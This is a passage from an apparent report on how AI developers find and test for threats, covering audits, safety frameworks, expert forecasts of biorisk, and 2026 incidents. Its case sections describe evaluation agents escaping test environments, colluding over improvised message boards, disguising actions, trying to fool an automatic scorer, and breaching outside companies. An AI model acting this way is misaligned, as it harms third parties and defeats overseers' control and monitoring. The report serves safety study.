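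A team can measure how much the opening instruction matters by running the audit several times, with some instructions that name a harm and others that only describe an ordinary day in a customer's life. If the agent pays twice only when the instruction mentions double payments, the audit has confirmed a threat that was already on the list. The audit could have found the fault without the list if it also occurs when the auditing model is given an ordinary task, such as ordering dinner. The team should also have people read a random sample of transcripts, including those scored as harmless.

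### From a failure to a threat

A map of topics, like the one Weidinger and colleagues drew, shows what testers talked about but is a poor guide to how many threats they found. Suppose one tester has the shopping agent place 1,000 orders in 20 kinds of shop, and it goes wrong 30 times, always because of the button that skips the checkout. Another tester has it place 50 orders with a single pharmacy and finds three different faults. The first tester covered far more topics and recorded ten times as many failures, but found only one threat, while the second found three. To see this, the team has to sort the failures by cause and consequence instead of by topic.

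An evaluation team also has to establish that a failure is real. In the crowdworkers' study, 916 attempts sought personal information, and the chatbots sometimes supplied an address. The researchers looked into some of these addresses, which appeared to be neither real nor accurate. The chatbot had still behaved badly, but an address that does not exist cannot be used to find someone. For other details, such as social security numbers, the researchers could not easily tell whether the information was real.

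Other answers need an expert to judge them. A crowdworker can get a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb without knowing whether the explanation would work, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know which of their workers could judge this. Agreement among the three reviewers of each conversation was only 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even on the simpler yes-or-no question of whether an attempt had succeeded.

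Even a real failure is a threat only if some chain of steps leads from it to harm. When a crowdworker asks a chatbot for an insult and gets one, only the crowdworker reads it. The failure could become part of a threat scenario if, for example, someone used the chatbot to write a thousand insults a day to a classmate. To assess that scenario, the team would need information that the original conversation doesn't contain: how much faster the bully can work with the chatbot, whether the messages would get through the school's filters, and how they would affect the classmate.

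## What developers' documents and surveys of experts show

The companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide which threats to test for, but outsiders rarely see them do it. Much of the public evidence comes from safety frameworks, documents in which a company describes how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Surveys of experts give some evidence about what a company could learn by asking specialists.

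### What companies promise to do

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the search for threats typically begins with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. One way to find these is to study precedents such as the Morris Worm, which disabled a large part of the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world in 2017. But a company that studies only famous disasters may miss less dramatic threats, as the reactor designers did when they concentrated on burst pipes and neglected small leaks.

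Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* describes an unusually explicit process for finding threats. Meta holds workshops with experts, including outsiders where relevant, to look for new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios, and designs new assessments for any they find. It promises to do this periodically, and also whenever one of its models is found to be able to carry out a whole threat scenario. The second trigger makes sense because a model that can complete one listed scenario may also be able to complete others that nobody has written down.

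In April 2026, Meta published a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Its outcomes and scenarios still come from threat modelling exercises with internal experts and, "where appropriate", external ones. Version 1.1 specifies who takes part in the exercises, but not whether they work through fixed prompts or have an open discussion.

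Other companies say more about which risks they cover than about how they found them. These examples come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which examined twelve companies' documents:

| Company | What its framework says about choosing or finding risks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gives criteria for including a risk, among them that it is plausible, measurable, severe and new |
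| Google DeepMind | Covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that does AI research |
| Cohere | Leaves out nuclear risks and AI that copies itself, because research on their likelihood is immature |
| Amazon and G42 | Suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks |
| NVIDIA | Says it may test for "emerging risks" |

Some of these reasons could keep a new threat off the list. A company that includes only measurable risks can set clear limits for them, but it will leave out a new danger until somebody invents a test for it. Cohere's reason, that research on a risk is immature, is weaker, because a company that builds AI models is in a good position to improve that research and is less likely to do so if it leaves the risk out.

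### Low marks for finding the unknown

In the December 2025 study that compared these documents, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, also scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the practice, and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it. For risk identification, the researchers asked whether a company classifies known risks and justifies what it leaves out, has a process for discovering unknown risks, and works out how risks would turn into harm.

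| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Risk identification overall | 7% to 32%, median 16% |
| Covering known risks | Highest: OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43% |
| Searching for unknown risks | 0% to 10% for every company |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm | 4% to 41%, highest: Meta |

A company that combined the twelve companies' best practices on every criterion would still score only 47% for risk identification, so failing to adopt each other's practices only partly explains their low scores. None of the twelve had published much about how it would find dangers outside its chosen categories.

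Meta's score for unknown risks looks too low, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that no company explicitly says it intends to discover new categories of risk, but in version 1.1 of its framework, Meta promises workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes. The criterion is mainly about open-ended red teaming, which may explain why Meta got so little credit for the workshops. Workshops have an advantage over red teaming here because participants can consider harms that a model can't cause yet. But Meta doesn't commit to any particular way of searching, so a middling score would have been fairer.

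The scores also depend on a standard that SaferAI's researchers helped to write, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers acknowledge that the standard is aspirational, and that SaferAI had helped G42 with its framework. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch also considered broader safety work.

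More importantly, the study grades what companies publish, not what they do. A company may search more thoroughly than its framework promises. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but SaferAI's researchers did not count research papers and were unsure whether the red teaming was still a regular practice. OpenAI's tests of wrong purchases appeared in a system card, which was also outside the study. A company may also do less than it promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card.

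Developers also revise these documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists frameworks from five leading developers dated between April and September 2025. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced theirs, so the scores don't describe those companies' current promises. The twelve companies in the study may also be unusually open, since six others had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks and had not done so.

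### A fixed list and an open-ended duty in the EU

The European Union asks AI companies to look for risks beyond a fixed list. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Following the code does not prove compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deals with "systemic" risks, which arise from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale damage.

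The fixed list has four entries. Every company that signs must assess the risk of:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. loss of control over a model
3. large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
4. harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

These four stay on the list whatever the company's own search finds. The company must also look for others, starting with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In compiling it, the company must consider general information about AI, what it knows about its own and similar models, accidents and near misses, and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office tells it. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk to decide which are systemic, and writes scenarios for those that are.

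Suppose a company makes the model behind thousands of shopping agents. An employee realises that the agents could respond to a rumour by buying up pharmacies' stock of a medicine, and adds this to the list under public health. The code includes interactions between AI systems as a possible source of risk, but it also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Last year's agent could buy medicine too, so the company might argue that the threat isn't systemic and drop it. The company would then have no test for the shortage, even though it had followed the procedure.

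The code says much more about where to get information than about how to search for risks. It suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and public consultations, and lets the company choose among them. It calls the process "structured", meaning that the company compiles, analyses and selects risks in that order. A team could produce the list with a HAZOP worksheet or a free discussion.

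The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but this requirement appears in the part on analysing risks that the company has already identified. A company that runs such tests only for the four fixed risks may notice something surprising about cyberattacks but never examine what its model does in a pharmacy. Monitoring after release could fill this gap, since the company has to consider the results when it identifies risks again, but by then people would already be using the agents to shop.

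The AI Office could help with the open-ended search by passing on what it learns about new dangers. When the code was finished, the experts who led the drafting worried that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI, and they recommended a special unit for this. Without one, the companies may have to supply most of the ideas for the open-ended list themselves.

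### When lists agree because people copied them

The four risks in the code closely resemble the categories that most companies in SaferAI's study already monitored. According to the code, its list takes international approaches into account, so some of the agreement must come from people reading each other's work. Some could also come from many people independently finding the same main dangers.

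The same problem affects larger collections such as the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its creators found that many existing lists of AI risks were uncoordinated and used words such as "privacy" to mean different things. They extracted the individual risks from these lists and sorted them by cause and by the area in which the harm occurs. The version used in a survey in late 2025 contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 narrower categories.

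An evaluation team that uses the repository as a checklist benefits from reading done by 74 groups of authors. But the number of documents that mention a risk is poor evidence of its importance. Suppose 60 documents mention biological weapons and three mention obedient agents that cause a shortage. If 50 of the 60 took that risk from the same two earlier reports, the high count mostly reflects how many people read those reports, though biological weapons may still be the greater danger.

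Copying also makes coverage look better than it is. Suppose two lists each contain 20 threats and share 18 of them. The fishing formula estimates a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 18, or about 22. The two lists together contain 22 different threats, so the search seems complete. But if the second author copied the first list and changed two entries, the overlap is a result of the copying, and the estimate is no evidence of how many threats exist.

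A team can look for signs of copying by checking which documents cite each other and whether they leave out the same things. If two lists of threats share an odd gap, one may have been copied from the other. It is even more useful to have a few people write their lists before they read anyone else's, because any agreement among them is much less likely to come from copying.

### Asking 272 experts to rank risks

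MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries about the repository's 24 categories. The survey used the Delphi method over three rounds, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk in their own field, the experts estimated how severe the harm would be by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and damage such as the collapse of democratic norms.

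If companies and governments take no additional measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These five had the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
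| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The experts expected practical, affordable countermeasures to reduce the harm from every risk, but they still gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

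A team can learn very little from the order of the top five, because three of them have the same average severity and all the confidence intervals overlap. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or weapons, so two experts worried about the same event might have recorded it under different categories.

The high probabilities partly reflect a broad definition of catastrophe. During a pilot test, the researchers raised the minimum loss that counts as a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. An expert who expects AI-assisted fraud to cost the world $25 billion a year would still predict a catastrophe within five years, even if nobody dies. Forecasters in tournaments have estimated probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for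 far larger disasters, so the figures are hard to compare.

How the experts were selected may also have raised the estimates. Some volunteered, and each rated the severity only of risks they knew about, which are probably the ones they worry about most. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The order changed when everyone could choose their top three concerns from all 24 risks. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

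A company could use such a ranking to decide which category to test first, but the survey was not designed to find new threats. It asked every expert about the same 24 categories. One of these, harm to AI systems themselves, did not fit the severity scale, and experts interpreted the question in different ways. The researchers left the result out of their main figures and warned readers that the low ratings did not mean the issue was unimportant. The warfarin clinic's staff had a similar problem with patients' understanding of their treatment.

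### What biologists expected of AI

Researchers can better test expert judgement about biological weapons, because they can compare some forecasts with results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how language models might change the risk of an epidemic. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The institute summarises the results in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

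The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030. But the institute and a partner organisation found that OpenAI's o3 had reached this level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

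The experts had expected a large increase in risk from an ability they thought was years away. A company that had asked them in early 2025 which tests were urgent might have postponed the test that mattered most. Forecasters without specialist knowledge also expected such abilities to take until about 2030, so asking them instead would not have helped.

The experts gave the 1.5% figure in answer to a hypothetical question, so it may not be their estimate now. Once a condition has come true, people may decide that it matters less than they had thought, perhaps because answering questions about experiments is easier than carrying them out.

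A later survey tested what people do with actual results, though it used a different panel. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict a trial in which beginners attempted three laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. "Superforecasters" are people with a record of accurate predictions. The panel also included 30 biosecurity experts, whose median forecasts fell between those of the two groups shown here:

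| Median forecast of beginners who would complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, but most of their error was in predicting how beginners would do without AI (the first column). They expected nearly a third of beginners to succeed with only the internet, when fewer than one in fourteen did. Their predictions of AI's effect were, if anything, closer to the truth than the superforecasters'. The virologists' medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. With only 17 virologists, the difference between them and the rest of the panel could also be chance (p = 0.07 for the group with language models and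 0.18 for the group without).

Across the surveys, people underestimated how soon AI would do well on a demanding virology test but overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work. A team that knew only about the first error might conclude that experts always underestimate AI, and then raise the experts' forecasts about laboratory work when those were already too high.

Three months later, the researchers told the participants the results, and 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also became more similar, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that information can build consensus. But the participants had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group without being persuaded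 by the evidence.

Most participants also lowered their forecasts for future trials. They now expected 7% of beginners with language models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have given too much weight to one result, because the trial used models from the summer of 2025. If models' ability to help with laboratory work improves as quickly as their scores on written tests have improved, 11% will be too low.

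### Which part of an expert's answer to trust

A team that invites a virologist usually hopes she can explain how the harm would happen, estimate how likely it is, and predict what AI will be able to contribute. There is much better evidence that experts can do the first of these than the other two.

There is reasonable evidence that experts know how harm happens, although neither biology survey tested this directly. The cybersecurity expert who noticed all three falsified estimates is one small example, and the baker who knew the deadline for Saturday orders shows how such knowledge can complete a threat scenario. In the 2025 biology survey, experts imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers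 and orders. Such an answer requires knowing what an attacker would have to buy, and a developer with no training in biology might not think of the DNA order.

An expert can know every step of a procedure without knowing how often other people fail at it. The virologists' forecast for beginners with only the internet is an example. An expert who has grown cells for twenty years may have forgotten how many she killed in her first month. A team should therefore ask experts which steps students usually fail, and then check the answers with real beginners.

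Teams have much less reason to trust experts' estimates of likelihood. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Nobody can soon find out who was right, because an event with a yearly chance of 0.3% happens about once in 333 years. A team can still use such numbers to learn which safeguards an expert considers important, but it shouldn't use them to choose between two threats with similar estimates.

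The claim that experts can foresee what AI will do has the least support. In both surveys, biology experts and skilled forecasters made large errors about AI. The evaluation team has an advantage over the panel because it can test the model. It can show a virologist the current model's advice to a beginner whose cells have just died and ask whether that advice would save the next batch, instead of asking her to predict how much AI will help beginners.

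## Case reports: what threat lists caught and missed

A threat list helps only if somebody writes the threat down before it occurs, somebody tests for it, and the result changes a decision. OpenAI's work on wrong purchases in 2025 met all three conditions and ended with an agent that usually asked before it paid. Other cases failed at one of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. A team that never thought of a threat needs a better way to search for threats, but another workshop would do little for a team that ignored its own test results.

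Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether a threat list caught a threat. After an accident, almost any old document seems to contain a warning, because readers now know what to look for. For example, "AI systems may interact in unexpected ways" seems like a prediction once two agents have caused damage together, but it is too vague for anyone to have written a test from it. A fair comparison uses documents dated before the event and counts only the threats they specified.

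### Beginners in a laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biology. Specialists have objected that these tests leave out hands-on skills that people usually learn from a teacher at the bench, such as keeping a sample free of germs or seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. If they are right, a model could score very well and still give little help to a beginner who wants to make a virus.

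*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus that makes cells glow green.

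The virologists and superforecasters misjudged the outcome of this trial. Four people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to rule out a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised 6.6% to about 12%.

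There are some signs of a modest benefit. In the cell task, 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without (p = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who gives up early in a task is missing from all its later steps. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

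The specialists were right that a high score on a written test is weak evidence of how a beginner will do at the bench, but hands-on skill explains only part of the gap. The cell task depends on such skill, so it should have been difficult, yet more than half of the beginners completed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, so videos may replace some of what a teacher would show.

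The DNA task went worse than expected, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. This matters for predicting the next result because a better model can avoid these errors, even though it cannot improve anyone's manual skill. Hong and colleagues mention that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of them.

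The trial covered only the middle of the threat scenario. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of taking one product from start to finish. They also had trouble predicting what beginners would find hard. On the second day, they relaxed the requirement for passing a preparatory exercise in measuring small amounts of liquid because so few people had met it.

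In this case, specialists stated an objection and researchers tested it, but it is harder to identify a decision that the result changed. The best-documented effect is that many forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result to estimate the worst that the most capable models could do. OpenAI and Anthropic also each released a new model during the trial.

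### Nine attacks with a person behind each

Cybersecurity specialists have far more incidents to learn from than biologists do. Murray and colleagues rely on this record when they choose which attacks to model, but add "a few novel aspects" for variety. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion report from December 2025, uses their method to produce nine scenarios. These include amateurs who trick employees by email, gangs that lock a company's files, saboteurs who attack infrastructure, and states that spy. Four security experts helped refine the list over several rounds.

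The companion report gives four rules for choosing attacks: prefer those that have been common, remove unrealistic ones, keep those where AI should help noticeably, and drop near-duplicates. None of the rules requires a new kind of attack. Two of the attacks appear twice, once against a small target and once against a large one, to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended victims. This is a sensible extension of old knowledge, but only the size of the victim is new in the second version.

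To estimate how much AI would help, the modellers then looked at two dozen sets of tests and used results from two, both made up of hacking tasks. Email fraud was on the threat list, but neither set measures how well a model deceives people, which is the main skill in that crime. For the steps that rely on deception, the estimators had to infer a model's ability from its skill at hacking, a limitation the modellers acknowledge. The modellers also advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

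All nine scenarios have a human attacker because the calculation multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes. The steps of each attack come from ATT&CK, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that such frameworks are built retrospectively from observed behaviour. The scenarios are explicitly about misuse, so they deliberately leave out an AI system that attacks on its own. But a team that used them as its only checklist for cyberattacks would have had no reminder to consider that possibility.

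Real attacks were already relying less on people. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns from 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the other, which Anthropic reported in November, a Chinese state-sponsored group left 80% to 90% of the tactical work to AI. Both fit the nine scenarios fairly well, since people were behind them, but they took place before the scenarios came out, so the fit doesn't count as a successful prediction.

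### What was on paper before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Some agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

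OpenAI had probably foreseen that agents might leave the test environment, because it had controls against unauthorised outside connections before the incident. Its technical report of August 2026, written after the incident, explains that it ran such tests in isolation with these controls in place.

OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks had also described the necessary ability. Jackson and colleagues' tables, published in January 2026, include a threshold from OpenAI's framework for a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Meta's framework listed a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network.

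The threat lists mentioned cooperation between agents only in general terms. The EU's 2025 code of practice includes interactions between AI systems as a possible source of risk, and the grid of catastrophes that Koessler and Schuett described in 2023 has a row for several interacting systems. Neither is as specific as "copies that should work separately find each other and share the work", which a team could have tested. Applying the guideword "as well as" to the intention "an agent works on its own task" might have produced this threat, because the deviation is that the agent works on another agent's task as well.

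Harm caused by the evaluation itself is the hardest kind to find in the earlier lists. None of the nine cyber scenarios, and none of the thresholds in Jackson and colleagues' tables, involves an attack that starts from a company's own test. Koessler and Schuett came close when they suggested asking how a model might avoid being shut down during an evaluation, but their example is about a developer losing control of its model and doesn't include harm to other companies.

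This gap resembles the one in the warfarin clinic, where staff searched a diagram of their own work and missed what happened between organisations. An evaluation team usually diagrams the product and its users but leaves itself out. Suppose the shopping team builds a fake bakery but forgets to disconnect the agent from the real one. The agent orders 400 cakes, and a real baker starts making them. None of the threats the team has listed so far would have led it to check the connection.

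A test of dangerous abilities can be riskier than ordinary use because evaluators remove safeguards to see everything the model can do. OpenAI later measured how often its agents tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. In early experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in its public products cut the rate of these attempts by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The evaluation had to omit these protections to measure the model's full ability, so it depended more on the isolation of the test environment.

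### Warnings from May to July

By the time of the breach, people at OpenAI had seen agents do several of these things. OpenAI's report gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed examples of both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation | The staff on call advised that the evaluation need not stop |
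| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down an internal service, and staff found that agents had gained control of it | Took the service offline and began to close the weaknesses |
| 7 July | – | Resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and began to reach the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led staff to connect the agents with the break-in | Stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |

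Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one need different remedies. One group saw the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand why it mattered. Better reporting between teams could have fixed that.

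On 27 June, however, the OpenAI staff who investigated missed very little. The alarm worked, and they linked it to the right evaluation and to the message board. Staff at Knight Capital generally did not read the 97 emails that carried a warning, whereas OpenAI's staff investigated theirs and decided that it was not serious enough to stop the evaluation. An additional alarm might therefore have led to the same decision.

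Judging that decision fairly requires knowing how many similar alarms staff had investigated that spring and rightly dismissed. If there were 300, letting the evaluation continue was an ordinary decision that turned out badly, but if there were three, it was a poor one. Readers of the report can also see the events of May and June side by side, which the staff could not do at the time.

In early July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses that the agents had used. This narrow repair resembles Knight's response to its 2011 accident. Within a day of the restart, agents were exchanging messages by another method, and they soon found another way out.

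The agents still had a reason to look for one, because many of their tasks were probably impossible. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks in the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The earliest episode in OpenAI's account, on 8 May, also began when an agent could not complete a task as intended. A team that put "agent tries to leave the test environment" at the head of a fishbone diagram and kept asking why would have had a good chance of finding the impossible tasks. Removing them would have led fewer agents to test the environment's security, though it would not have made the environment secure.

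Waiting also allowed the problem to grow. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes been rewarded in training after using tools or connections they were not supposed to use, which makes such behaviour more likely. A mechanical fault such as a leaking valve can also get worse if nobody repairs it, but training does not reinforce it. In one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Most of the attack came from an internal research model, and agents running on it had trained while the message board and the internet were open to them.

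OpenAI learned about the breach partly from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

The company stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July and began to rebuild its test environments with several independent barriers. It also set a new rule for serious alarms from the system that monitors the models' reasoning. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to pause the evaluation, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule addresses the failure to act more directly than another sensor would.

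OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company already knew what the July attack looked like when it made the claim, and the monitor may not recognise a different attack. In a stronger test, a separate group would plant several kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor's builders have not seen and count how many the monitor detects.

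### Two accounts of why the agents did it

The first explanation of an incident can lead a team to list the wrong threat. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for answers that would help them pass their test. A team that read this might have listed "agents steal answer keys" as a threat and moved its answer keys somewhere safer.

METR reached a different conclusion a month later. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. If this is right, hiding the answer keys would have done little to prevent it, and a better entry for the list would be "agents attack whatever they believe decides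 their score". But OpenAI's own report, published on the same day, describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online, so the motive for the attack isn't entirely settled.

METR's account is independent, but its scope was narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looking mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they considered the agents often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its own actions.

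METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR's remit did not cover the warnings from May or OpenAI's handling of the incident. There is independent evidence about what the agents did in July, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided before then comes from OpenAI. The company had reasons to be frank, and its report is quite unflattering, but it also chose which signals to describe. The argument that OpenAI foresaw the threat but failed to act on it therefore relies mainly on the company's own record.

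### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July gave other developers a new entry for their threat lists, and Anthropic used it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also reached the internet during hacking evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

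The dates in Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* show a different kind of gap from OpenAI's. The earliest incident took place in April, and evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months when the company began to search its transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations that same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, adds that Anthropic later paused some training and tightened its security.

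This is one of the clearest examples of a team learning from another's failure record. Unlike in the Knight exercise, the source was only two days old and almost identical to the target, so Anthropic hardly needed to map one onto the other. A shopping company that read the same disclosure would have to do more work, and might end up asking whether its fake shops are connected to real ones.

The three Claude models mistakenly assumed that they were still in a simulation. This is the opposite of a model that recognises a test and behaves well only there. Applying the guideword "reverse" to "the model notices that it is in a test" leads directly to this threat. After release, a shopping agent trained mostly in fake shops may also treat a real shop with an odd product name as another exercise and spend real money carelessly. The team can look for this by giving the agent the same order several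 times, with and without signs that the shop is fake, and comparing how often it asks before paying.

Such behaviour may be too rare for an ordinary test to reveal. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. If the risk were the same in every run, a team that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one case. But the risk was surely uneven, because the six runs belong to only three incidents and faulty settings were involved. Ten runs with the faulty settings might be more likely to show the problem than a thousand with correct ones. For such a threat, checking the settings before the test is likely to be more useful than running the test more often.

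Lowenstein Sandler also cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. The known cases are a poor sample. A company that finds a threat on its list, tests it and quietly fixes the fault rarely makes the news, so a collection of incidents will make threat lists look worse than they are. But a company that has never searched its transcripts has no incidents to disclose. Anthropic had no known breach of this kind until July 2026, although its earliest had happened in April. Before a team takes reassurance from another developer's clean record, it should find out how many runs that developer has reviewed and what it was looking for.
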